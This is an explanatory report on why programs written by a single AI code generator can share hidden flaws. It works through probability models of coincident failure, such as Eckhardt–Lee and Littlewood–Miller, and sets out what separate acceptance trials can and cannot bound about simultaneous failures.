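# Common-mode flaws in programs and designs made by one AI generator

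## What a common-mode flaw is and why separate trials may miss it

A common-mode flaw is a defect that many products share because they have a common source. For example, two backup pumps with the same badly made seal protect a plant less well than two pumps without a shared flaw, because whatever ruins one seal may ruin the other. AI models now write much of the new code at some large companies, and one model may write thousands of programs that have nothing else in common. If the model tends to make a certain mistake, many of those programs may contain it.

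Suppose a company has an AI model write 100 different programs. One calculates night staff's pay, another sounds an alarm when a cold-store door stays open too long, and another charges for parking. The company tests each program on 1,000 ordinary inputs, finds no errors and puts all 100 to use. But every program measures elapsed time by subtracting one reading of the local clock from another, which works except on the two nights a year when the clocks change. When they go back from 02:00 to 01:00 in late October, someone who works from 22:00 to 06:00 has worked nine hours, but the payroll program pays for eight. A door that opened at 01:50, before the change, has been open for twenty minutes when the clock shows 01:10, but the alarm program calculates minus forty minutes. The parking program undercharges. None of the company's 100,000 tests involved a night when the clocks changed, so they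 could not reveal the error.

The AI model here is the *generator*, a term that also covers a model together with the tools around it, such as software that lets the model run the code it writes. Each of the 100 programs is an *artifact*, one program or design that a generator produced and someone put to use. The company gave each artifact a *separate trial*, testing it by itself and accepting it on its own results. The clock change is the *trigger*, the input or condition under which a flaw causes a failure. A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more artifacts fail on the same input or under the same condition, as the payroll program and the door alarm did.

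Flaws and failures do not match one to one. Two artifacts can share a flaw but never fail together because only one ever encounters the conditions that trigger it. Two programs with different mistakes can also fail on the same difficult input. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve large language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text and code) write programs for 224 contest-style problems. They then inspected faulty programs by hand and found that programs whose failures followed different patterns often had the same root cause. A count of coincident failures is therefore a rough measure of common-mode flaws and can overestimate or underestimate them.

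How rare a trigger is depends on who supplies the inputs. The clocks change only twice a year, but an attacker who knows of a flaw can send the triggering input to every artifact on the same day. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that a vulnerability which comes from a coding practice exists wherever an author followed that practice. If one or a few AI systems write most software, otherwise unconnected organisations may end up with the same vulnerability. Even a long trial on ordinary inputs estimates only how often an artifact fails in ordinary use, so it doesn't measure how often the artifact would fail under attack.

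Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured something close to the clock-change case in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave AI coding agents (models with tools to write, run and correct code on their own) the specification of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed all 200 acceptance tests. On a million further random inputs, 27 of them made no errors, and most of the errors in the other 21 came from one piece of geometry.

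Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains all three points, but the faulty ones found the circle that passes through all three. These are the same circle if the triangle has no obtuse angle, so the mistake is then harmless. For a long, flat triangle they differ greatly. With points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing them has radius 5, while the circle through them has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they do not. The mistake matters only when the triangle is obtuse and the given radius lies between the radii of the two circles. Random inputs seldom produce that combination in a case where it changes the output, so the mistake went undetected in 200 tests. It appeared in all three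 programming languages used in the experiment and in programs from several companies' agents.

### Copies, versions and a generator's artifacts

Discussions of common-mode failure often run together three situations in which the evidence means different things.

The simplest case of a common-mode flaw is a defect in one program copied to many machines. Every copy has the same defects as the original, so testing one copy tests them all, and the only open question is how many machines will simultaneously meet the conditions that trigger a defect. Such incidents show how much damage a single source can do, but because the copies are identical, they are not evidence of how likely two *different* products are to share a defect.

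*Versions* are programs that separate authors write to the same specification. In N-version programming, engineers run several versions together and take the majority output, hoping that the versions will fail on different inputs. Experiments since 1986 have found that they often fail on the same ones. Versions are convenient to study because they all accept the same inputs, so a researcher can run every version on a million cases and count exactly how often they fail together, as Ron and colleagues did.

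Unlike copies or versions, the company's 100 programs do different jobs, and no single input could go to both the payroll program and the door alarm. They can still face the same kind of condition, such as a clock change, an empty list or a surname with an apostrophe. This report is about many different artifacts from one generator, which are the hardest of the three cases to measure because nobody can run them all on the same data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from copies and versions, and it needs adjusting to fit this case.

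Experiments with versions differ from the company's case in two ways, which have opposite effects. Versions share a specification, which can cause them to fail together. The company's programs largely lack this cause, since a payroll program and a door alarm have different specifications. However, the interceptor experiment spread its programs over 23 models and kept at most one program for each combination of agent, model and language, while the company used one model for everything. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model were highly similar in structure, and that majority voting helped less when all the programs came from one model. The experiments with many models therefore probably understate the company's problem in this respect.

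### How artifacts come to share a flaw

A flaw can reach many artifacts by at least five routes.

- Training data: models learn from overlapping bodies of existing code, and a mistake that is common there can reappear in what they write.
- Habits of the model: where a task leaves a choice open, a model tends to choose the same way each time, and a bad choice recurs along with the good ones.
- An ambiguous specification: a requirement that permits two readings invites the same misreading from every generator, and from people too.
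- A shared prompt or library: a company that puts the same instructions ahead of every request, or has every program call the same package of ready-made code, copies any mistake in them into every artifact.
- Selection by the same test: a test removes the flaws that it can detect, so the accepted artifacts have in common whatever it cannot.

The interceptor experiment contains clear examples of the last three. Two of the specification's conditions concern an angle, but they leave unclear whether a program should measure the inside angle or the one that completes the full turn. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can when a program compares numbers with a small tolerance, as the comparison function that Ron and colleagues supplied to every agent does. Selection was done by an acceptance screen, which rejected 21 of 69 attempts. Of those, 12 had produced no usable program,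 5 crashed at once, and only 4 gave a wrong answer on a test. The screen was good at catching programs that did not work, but it let through programs with the wrong circle.

AI models also have habits in more ordinary decisions. GitHub, the largest host of program code, reports that AI agents choose from a narrower range of programming languages when nobody specifies one, and pick TypeScript most often (@IT, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, 2026, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual survey). Choosing TypeScript is not a flaw, but the same regularity in how a model measures elapsed time or checks a password would be riskier.

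How a flaw arose matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Switching to a second model removes habits peculiar to the first, but it does less about training data that both models learned from and doesn't clarify an ambiguous specification. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and warns that counting providers may overstate the diversity of a set of models. Nogueira and colleagues similarly found that mixing models in code generation reduced the overlap in failures but left it far above what chance predicts.

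Lohn suggests that instructing an AI system to vary its approach might be enough to make common-mode failures rarer than they are today, when so much software already relies on the same libraries and cloud services. This is possible, and a human workforce can't be adjusted so easily. But in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the benefit of combining several programs depended much more on which models wrote them than on the prompting strategy or the programming language, which gives some reason to doubt that changing the prompt alone will be enough.

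### How much code AI writes

Nearly all published figures for the share of code written by AI come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check them. Google says AI generates 75 percent of its new code as of April 2026, up from 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent in autumn 2025, and that human developers review the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic makes the highest claim. Its finance chief said on a podcast that its model Claude writes "90%-plus" of its code. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, also reports claims of 60 percent at Airbnb, more than 65 percent of new code at Snap, and a rise from 29 to 84 percent in four months at the financial company Chime. Microsoft's figure of 20 to 30 percent dates from April 2025 and covers only some projects, as Jacobs notes in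 *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Thubron cautions that the numbers are not always comparable, since some firms count new code, others count the code they ship, and others count any work in which AI assisted.

GitHub's figures are newer and cover far more developers, though GitHub sells AI coding tools and is counting activity on its own platform. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that agents started over 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. @IT puts the September number at 110 million, about six times the March number. These figures count proposals that began with an agent's draft, so they do not show what share of finished code a model wrote.

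For common-mode flaws, the number of separate generators matters as much as the total amount they generate. GitHub's survey is somewhat reassuring on this point. Paying users of its Copilot assistant used 47 models in September 2026, up from 29 in May, and where developers chose the model themselves, no single model received as much as a quarter of the requests. Use can be much more concentrated within one organisation. Google's engineers, for example, mostly use the company's own Gemini models. The 47 models are also not fully independent sources if they come from a few families with overlapping training data.

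### What "each one passed" leaves open

Each pass is evidence that one artifact seldom fails on inputs like those in its trial. What the passes imply about several artifacts together depends on how their failures are correlated. Nogueira and colleagues call two programs failure-independent if, on every test, the probability that both fail equals the product of their separate probabilities of failing. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, independent programs would share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For two programs that each fail 10 of 1,000 tests, that average is 0.1, or one shared failure for every ten such pairs. Ten shared failures in a single pair would point to a common cause.

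Separate trials do not provide that comparison, and its absence matters most for the worst outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the company's 100 artifacts has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that its trial missed. The expected number of flawed artifacts is one, whether or not the flaws have a common source. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that ten or more artifacts are flawed is below one in ten million. If they all come from a single habit of the model, so that every artifact has the flaw or none does, the chance that all 100 are flawed is 1 percent. In both cases, the company's records would show 100 passes in 100 trials.

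If one generator has made *n* different artifacts and each has passed a separate trial, how probable is it that at least *k* of them fail under the same condition, where *k* is large enough to do serious harm? How much do the *n* passes lower that probability?

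## Probability models of programs that fail together

If program versions failed independently, the probability that they all fail together would be the product of their individual failure probabilities. Early users of N-version programming tended to assume independence as long as the teams writing the versions did not communicate. In 1985 two NASA researchers showed that even versions that share only a specification fail together more often than this product predicts if some inputs are harder to handle than others.

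### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider the population of all programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of them whose programs would give a wrong output on *x*, and therefore the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on *x*. They call θ the intensity of coincident errors, but most later work calls it the *difficulty function*.

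Any one version either always fails on a given input or never does, but θ(*x*) can lie between 0 and 1 because nobody knows in advance which version they will get. θ(*x*) depends only on whether outputs are wrong, whatever mistakes caused them. In the interceptor experiment, for example, programs that find the wrong circle add to θ only on inputs where that mistake changes the output.

If two versions are chosen independently at random and given the same input *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Their failures on this one input are independent because θ(*x*) already reflects how hard the input is.

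In use, however, the input varies too. If inputs arrive at random with their usual frequencies, a single version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, and a pair fails together with probability E[θ²]. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right would be the result if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

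They illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½(0.16) + ½(0.36) = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The probability is higher because both coins face the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

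The gap is much wider when a few inputs are far harder than the rest. Suppose 99 percent of inputs have θ = 0.001 and 1 percent have θ = 0.5.

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | θ | Contribution to E[θ] | Contribution to E[θ²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00000099 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00599 | 0.00250099 |

One version fails on about 0.6 percent of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on the same input with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036, which is one input in 28,000. The model gives 0.0025, or one in 400, which is about 70 times as high. When the first version has failed, the second fails with probability 0.0025/0.00599, or 42 percent, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. Hard inputs are only 1 percent of the total, but they account for 83 percent of the first version's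 failures, and the second version fails on half of them.

A low failure rate does not indicate that versions fail independently. If θ were 0.3 on every input, the versions would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent. The versions in the example fail fifty times less often, yet their failures are strongly dependent.

The same reasoning extends to any number of versions. The probability that at least *k* of *n* versions fail on the same input is

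E[ Σ C(*n*, *j*) θʲ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʲ ], with *j* running from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* versions from *n*. Eckhardt and Lee derived this for the case where *k* is a majority, because they wanted to know how often a majority vote would go wrong. With the figures in the table and 100 versions, the probability that 40 or more fail on the same input is about 1 percent, since a hard input usually defeats around half of them. If failures were independent at the same average rate, it would be less than 10⁻⁶⁰. Both figures are per input, so a busy system would soon see the first happen.

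Majority voting reduces failures less than it would if versions failed independently, and on the hardest inputs it increases them. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of versions that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, with no input on which more than a tenth of them fail. Getting a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model. On inputs where more than half the versions fail (θ > 0.5), adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. At θ = 0.6, the vote is wrong 65 percent of the time with three versions and 68 percent with five.

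### Two development processes

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development processes, for example with different programming languages or methods of testing. Process A then has its own difficulty function θA, and process B has θB. On a given input, one version from each process both fail with probability θA(*x*)θB(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives

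E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A mixed pair can therefore, in principle, fail together less often than independence would predict. Two programs made the same way cannot, because the corresponding term for them is a variance, which is never negative.

Suppose each process has the same figures as before, with θ = 0.5 on 1 percent of inputs and 0.001 on the rest, but no input is hard for both A and B. Each version still fails on 0.6 percent of inputs. On inputs that are hard for A, B fails only once in a thousand, and A fails as rarely on B's hard inputs. The probability that both fail together is 0.000011, less than a third of what it would be if their failures were independent.

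Even a small overlap in hard inputs reduces that advantage sharply. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the probability of joint failure rises to 0.00026, which is seven times the figure for independent failures but still only about a tenth of the figure for two versions from the same process.

Even without a negative covariance, a mixed pair is no worse than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This is because (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a mixed pair can still be worse than the better of those two pairs, because B may produce less reliable programs. They also note that the benefit does not extend to every arrangement, since a two-out-of-three vote sometimes does worse with three processes than with one.

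These results apply to versions that back each other up. The company's 100 programs are not backups for each other, and mixing generators affects them differently. Mixing two equally good generators changes how failures cluster but not their average number. Suppose 50 programs come from A and 50 from B, the two generators share no hard conditions, and the figures are as above. Hard conditions then arise twice as often, but each typically causes about 25 programs to fail instead of 50. The probability that 40 or more fail together drops from 1 percent to less than one in a million, while the probability that 20 or more fail together nearly doubles, to 1.9 percent. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on how many simultaneous failures it takes to do serious harm.

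Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) have since found one in some pairings of an old human-written program with an AI-written one, reported in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. The programs solved small contest problems, and the effect appeared in only some of the pools, so the result gives little reason to expect a negative covariance between two AI generators.

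### One generator as the only developer

When a single AI model writes every program, the relevant population is the programs it might produce, rather than a group of programmers. θ(*x*) becomes the probability that the model, with a given prompt and settings, writes a program that fails on *x*. Eckhardt and Lee's independence assumption fits this case rather well, because separate requests to a model are independent draws if no shared memory or files connect them, while human teams may talk to each other. However, θ has a different shape. A population of people usually includes some who avoid a given mistake, but a model with a systematic error makes it nearly every time, which moves θ towards 1 on the inputs that trigger it.

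A small example from Littlewood and colleagues shows how θ depends on who writes the programs. It has five possible inputs and four possible programs, which developers write with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The second and third programs fail on the same two inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail with probability 0.0037. If a generator always wrote the third program, θ would be 1 on that program's two bad inputs and 0 on the others. One program would then fail with probability 0.0085, and two or more would all fail together with the same probability. When θ is always 0 or 1, θ² equals θ, so a second program from the same source adds no protection.

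Choosing one generator for everything also adds a risk that the average difficulty conceals. Return to the example with 1 percent of hard inputs, and suppose that θ = 0.5 there because half of all generators always fail on those inputs and the other half never do. Two programs from different, randomly chosen generators fail together with probability 0.0025, as before. Two programs from the same randomly chosen generator fail together with probability 0.005, and if the first has failed, the second fails 83 percent of the time. In general,

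P(both fail) = (E[θ̄])² + Var(θ̄) + E[*V*],

where θ̄(*x*) is the average difficulty of *x* across generators and *V*(*x*) is the variance between generators on that input. The last term disappears if each program comes from a different generator. For a company that uses one generator, it means that a hard input defeats either all of its programs or none, and the company may not know which until the input arrives.

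A better generator does not necessarily reduce joint failures. If every program from a new model fails on the same 0.3 percent of inputs, half the rate in the example, then two of its programs fail together with probability 0.003, compared with 0.0025 for the less reliable programs in the table.

Almeida and colleagues measured difficulty directly by running large pools of programs on the same tests. One task asks for the prime factors of a factorial. On 98 of its 99 test cases, more than a fifth of the programs from commercial models failed. On most of those cases, at most 20 percent of the human-written programs failed. The researchers suspect that the models' programs broke a specific requirement, such as the exact output format. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, did little to make the programs fail on different tests in this task, although it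 helped in the other two. The pools combined several models and left out programs that failed every test, so the results do not give θ for any one generator. They suggest that extra randomness is a weak remedy when the error is systematic.

The company's artifacts never receive the same input *x*, but a parallel hardware model that Hughes published in 1987 shows how to handle that. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains that Hughes replaces the input with the operating environment, which covers everything from physical conditions to maintenance policy. θ(*e*) is then the probability that a randomly chosen component fails in environment *e*. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful, so a second pump is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, every pump fails in the same tenth of environments and none fails in the rest, so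 a pair of pumps fails as often as a single pump.

Littlewood extended this model by giving each component its own probability of failure in each environment, so that a component may fail today and work tomorrow under the same conditions. This suits the company's programs: the night the clocks go back is an environment, and the parking program fails in it only if a car is parked across the change. The equation for joint failure keeps the same form, with the variance now taken over conditions, but its result depends on how finely the analyst divides those conditions. If the analyst lumps the clock change together with every other night, θ for "night" is tiny and averaging removes the variance that matters.

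### Assumptions and limits

The models describe averages over all the pairs of programs that a process might produce, and a particular pair may do far better or worse. For example, two versions that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, even if most pairs from the same population do. The models therefore show that it isn't safe to assume versions fail independently, but someone still has to measure the reliability of a specific system.

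Calculating the probability of joint failure requires θ. For programs written by people, θ was practically unknowable because no project pays for hundreds of versions of the same program. With AI, researchers can afford that many versions, and Almeida and colleagues requested up to 2,000 programs per model for each task. But one can still estimate θ only for inputs that somebody thinks to try.

Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive at random, independently of each other and with fixed frequencies. An attacker who can choose the input breaks this assumption and could make about half of the versions in the worked example fail whenever they choose. Inputs may also depend on each other, as when an unusual condition lasts for hours, which can produce many failures in a row.

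The models also assume that versions share only their specification and the difficulty of the inputs, and that each version is finished. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* drops the second assumption and examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Suppose, in the worked example, that testing removes every failure on the easy inputs but none on the hard ones. A single version's failure rate falls from 0.6 to 0.5 percent, while the probability that two fail together stays at 0.25 percent. The chance that the second version fails when the first has failed therefore rises from 42 to 50 percent. Littlewood raises a similar doubt about the beta factor, a single number that engineers use for the share of failures with a common cause, because that share may grow as components improve.

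## What separate trials can and cannot bound

The models of joint failure take failure probabilities as given. A company that relies on one generator has to infer them from trials, and each trial mainly concerns a single artifact.

Suppose an artifact fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use. If a tester draws *k* inputs at random from real use, the artifact passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*k*. An artifact with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the *k* tests more than 95 percent of the time, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate after *k* tests without a failure is about 3/*k*. For the company's programs, which each passed 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.003.

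The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound. In the interceptor experiment, passing 200 acceptance tests gives a bound of 0.015, but Ron and colleagues measured an average failure rate of about 0.0004 on the million further inputs. Such a short trial also rejects few programs with rare errors. The 21 faulty programs averaged about 890 failures per million inputs, and a program that fails at that rate has an 84 percent chance of passing all 200 tests.

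A 95 percent bound does not mean that 95 percent of accepted artifacts satisfy it. If every program from some generator had a failure rate of 0.004, about 2 percent would pass 1,000 tests by luck, and all of those would fail more often than the bound allows.

The calculation also assumes that the trial inputs resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and add that the same program's reliability can differ greatly from site to site. The clocks change on two nights a year, so 1,000 nights drawn at random from the whole year would include five or six changes on average, with only a 0.4 percent chance of including none. Such a trial would almost certainly have exposed the payroll program's error. The company tested only ordinary nights, so its bound of 0.003 applies only to those.

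### Average loss and simultaneous loss

Expected numbers of failures add up whether or not the failures are independent. Call it a round when each of the 100 programs handles one input under the conditions of the same day. If every program has a failure rate of 0.003, the average is 0.3 failures per round. Separate trials on representative inputs therefore do limit the average number of failures, and they limit the average loss too if each failure costs the same however many others occur with it. (To be 95 percent confident in all 100 bounds at once, the company should use 7.6/*k* for each program, which raises the total to 0.76.)

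The same average is compatible with very different patterns of failure. The table compares three, all with a failure rate of 0.003 per program.

| How the 100 programs fail | Average failures per round | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of ten or more | Chance of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.3 | 0.55 | 26% | less than one in a trillion | practically zero |
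| In ten groups of ten, each with its own shared flaw and a trigger that never coincides with another group's | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3% | 3% | zero |
| All together, from one shared flaw | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Separate trials cannot distinguish these patterns, because each program has the same failure rate in all three. They do set a weak ceiling on simultaneous failures: ten or more programs can fail together in at most 3 percent of rounds, since ten failures in 3 percent of rounds already account for the average of 0.3 failures per round. The second pattern, in which ten flaws each affect ten programs, reaches this ceiling. It is therefore worse than the third, in which one flaw affects every program, if ten failures are enough to do serious harm. The third pattern is the worst if only the loss of all 100 matters. Based on the company's records, the chance of ten simultaneous failures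 could be anywhere from less than one in a trillion to 3 percent.

The variance of the number of failures shows how quickly dependence spreads the outcomes. For *M* artifacts with the same failure rate *p*, and an average correlation ρ between the failures of two artifacts, it is

*Mp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*M* − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent failures. The rest comes from the *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which adds a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With 100 artifacts, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance, and a correlation of 1 multiplies it by 100. In the Eckhardt–Lee example where 1 percent of inputs are hard, the correlation is 0.41, which multiplies the variance for 100 programs by 42. The variance doesn't determine the chance of ten or more failures, which also depends on how the shared flaws are grouped.

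Failures often do more harm when they happen together than when the same number are spread over time. For example, a company may have enough staff to do the work of two broken programs by hand, but not of fifty. If the harm grows with the square of the number that fail together, the average harm per round is 0.39 units when failures are independent and 30 units when all the programs share one flaw. Separate trials then cannot usefully bound even the average harm.

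The correlation is also hard to measure directly. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines this problem for several versions of one program. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Even if joint failures were a thousand times as frequent, or once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none. An engineer who then assumed independence would greatly overstate the system's reliability.

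Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove that programs fail independently when joint failures are frequent, but cannot prove it when the required failure rates are extremely low. Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. could rule out independence because the AI-written programs in their experiments failed often enough.

### Why a shared flaw is easier to find

Dependence also helps during testing, because when every artifact contains the same flaw, a trial of any of them can reveal it. If the flaw causes one failure per 100,000 trials, running 1,000 trials on one artifact reveals it 1 percent of the time. Running 1,000 trials on each of 100 artifacts, with different inputs, reveals it 63 percent of the time.

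If each artifact had its own unrelated flaw with the same failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would also be 63 percent, but repairing the flaw behind that failure would leave about 99 others. If the flaw is shared, one failure can lead to the repair of all 100 artifacts, provided that someone looks for the cause and checks the other artifacts for it. If the company repairs only the artifact that failed and accepts the other 99 because they passed, about 99 flawed artifacts remain in this case too. Accepting each artifact on its own results discards the information that makes a shared flaw easier to find.

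Pooling the trials also gives a much tighter bound. If the failure rates of the artifacts are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that every trial passes is about e to the power −*k*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …). If they all pass, the 95 percent upper bound on the *sum* of the failure rates is 3/*k*. For the company, that is 0.003 failures per round, instead of the 0.3 obtained by adding the separate bounds. The bound on the chance of ten or more simultaneous failures drops by the same factor, from 3 percent to 0.03 percent per round. These bounds hold however the artifacts share their flaws.

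That is a large improvement, though a 0.03 percent chance per round still adds up to about 10 percent over a year of daily rounds. The improvement also depends on counting every trial. If the company had asked the generator for 5,000 programs and kept only the 100 that passed, the full record would contain many failures, and the formula for a clean record would not apply.

Some evidence suggests that testing finds many shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes twenty programs that people wrote to do the same job. Testing found 61 distinct faults. Seven of these appeared in similar form in several programs, and at least one appeared in as many as 14 components. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

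### Trials that repeat each other

The company can count 100,000 trials only if their inputs are independent. If it ran all 100 programs on the same 1,000 inputs, a shared flaw with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would go undetected 99 percent of the time, just as if the company had tested a single program.

Tests of programs that do different jobs can have the same gaps, even though the programs can't use identical inputs. A tester may fill every trial from one list of names, none with an apostrophe, or run every trial with the computer's clock set to the same date. Suppose a flaw causes failures during one week of the year, and the company tests everything in a single week chosen at random. It has about a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw, whether it tests one program or 100. The chance of finding this kind of flaw depends on how many different weeks the trials cover, and it is zero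 if none of those weeks contains the trigger, as with the clock change.

One remedy is to estimate a separate failure rate for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026) does so for machine-learning components in automated driving, where a single failure rate would hide differences between situations. The company could likewise run 1,000 trials with simulated clock changes. If a program passed them all, its failure rate on clock-change nights would be below 0.003 with 95 percent confidence, and those nights would add less than 0.00002 to its average failure rate over the year. This works only for conditions that somebody thinks to test. If the generator also writes the tests, it may overlook the same conditions it missed when writing the program.

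Popov and Littlewood work out the effect of reusing tests in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They consider versions of one program and assume that every failure in testing leads to a perfect repair. Let ξ(*x*, *t*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version still fails on input *x* after testing with the set of tests *t*, and let ζ(*x*) be its average over all the sets of tests that a tester might draw. If two versions undergo different, independently drawn sets of tests, both fail on *x* afterwards with probability ζ(*x*)². If they undergo the same set, the probability is

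ζ(*x*)² + Var[ξ(*x*, *T*)]

where the variance is over the random choice of the set *T*. It is zero only if every set of tests is equally good at removing failures on *x*, which Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic.

For example, suppose 20 percent of untested versions fail on *x*, and half of all possible sets of tests would expose the flaw that causes the failure. If two versions are tested with different sets, each then fails on *x* with probability 0.1, and both fail with probability 0.01. If they are tested with the same set, either both could be repaired or neither could, so both fail with probability ½(0.2²) = 0.02, twice as high. The difference is larger if the generator always makes the mistake, because every untested version then fails on *x*. Two versions both fail half the time after a common set of tests and a quarter of the time after different sets. With 100 versions,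 a common set leaves either all of them flawed or none, each with probability one half.

When tests are hard to create but easy to run, it is better to merge the two versions' test sets and run every test on both versions. This makes each version more reliable and joint failures rarer, even though the versions become more alike. Separate sets make more sense when tests are easy to create but hard to run. Tests for AI-written programs are often of the first kind, because a computer can run thousands of them on a small program in seconds, but someone has to decide what the right answers are.

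Popov and Littlewood also suggest treating other shared influences as common tests. When one team discovers an ambiguity and the project sends every team the same clarification, the effect may resemble running the same test on every version and making the same repair. If the clarification is wrong, it introduces the same error into every version. An instruction that a company adds to every prompt after finding a bug could have either effect.

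In back-to-back testing, a tester runs two versions on the same input and treats any disagreement as a sign of failure. If versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, this method never detects their joint failures. Popov and Littlewood show that in this worst case, testing makes each version more reliable but leaves the chance of joint failure unchanged.

Doubt about whether trials are independent can weaken the evidence from even a long run of failure-free tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who suspects that test outcomes depend on one another. Under some prior beliefs, additional failure-free tests eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below a given bound, because a very long run without failures is also what one would expect if each test largely repeated the one before.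 If the assessor thinks the program may be perfect, further failure-free tests no longer reduce confidence, but confidence levels off below certainty.

### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems even one failure would be catastrophic. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free testing would justify such a claim. They modelled an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, who has watched a program run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without one is

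*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first complete a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours must therefore get nearly all of their confidence in that level of reliability from other evidence.

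Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini estimated that, in tests of one command and control system, the mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A fault like that hardly matters in a single program. If 10,000 artifacts shared one, it would cause about two failures a year if they met its trigger at different times, or 10,000 failures at once if they all met it together.

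Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing many copies at once would help. They estimated the expected time until the first failure for a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing ten thousand different artifacts that share a flaw would speed up the search for that flaw in the same way, but not enough for requirements this strict. Testing is more practical for programs that run rarely and that a computer can test quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 16 days. A monthly payroll calculation might meet these conditions, though checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

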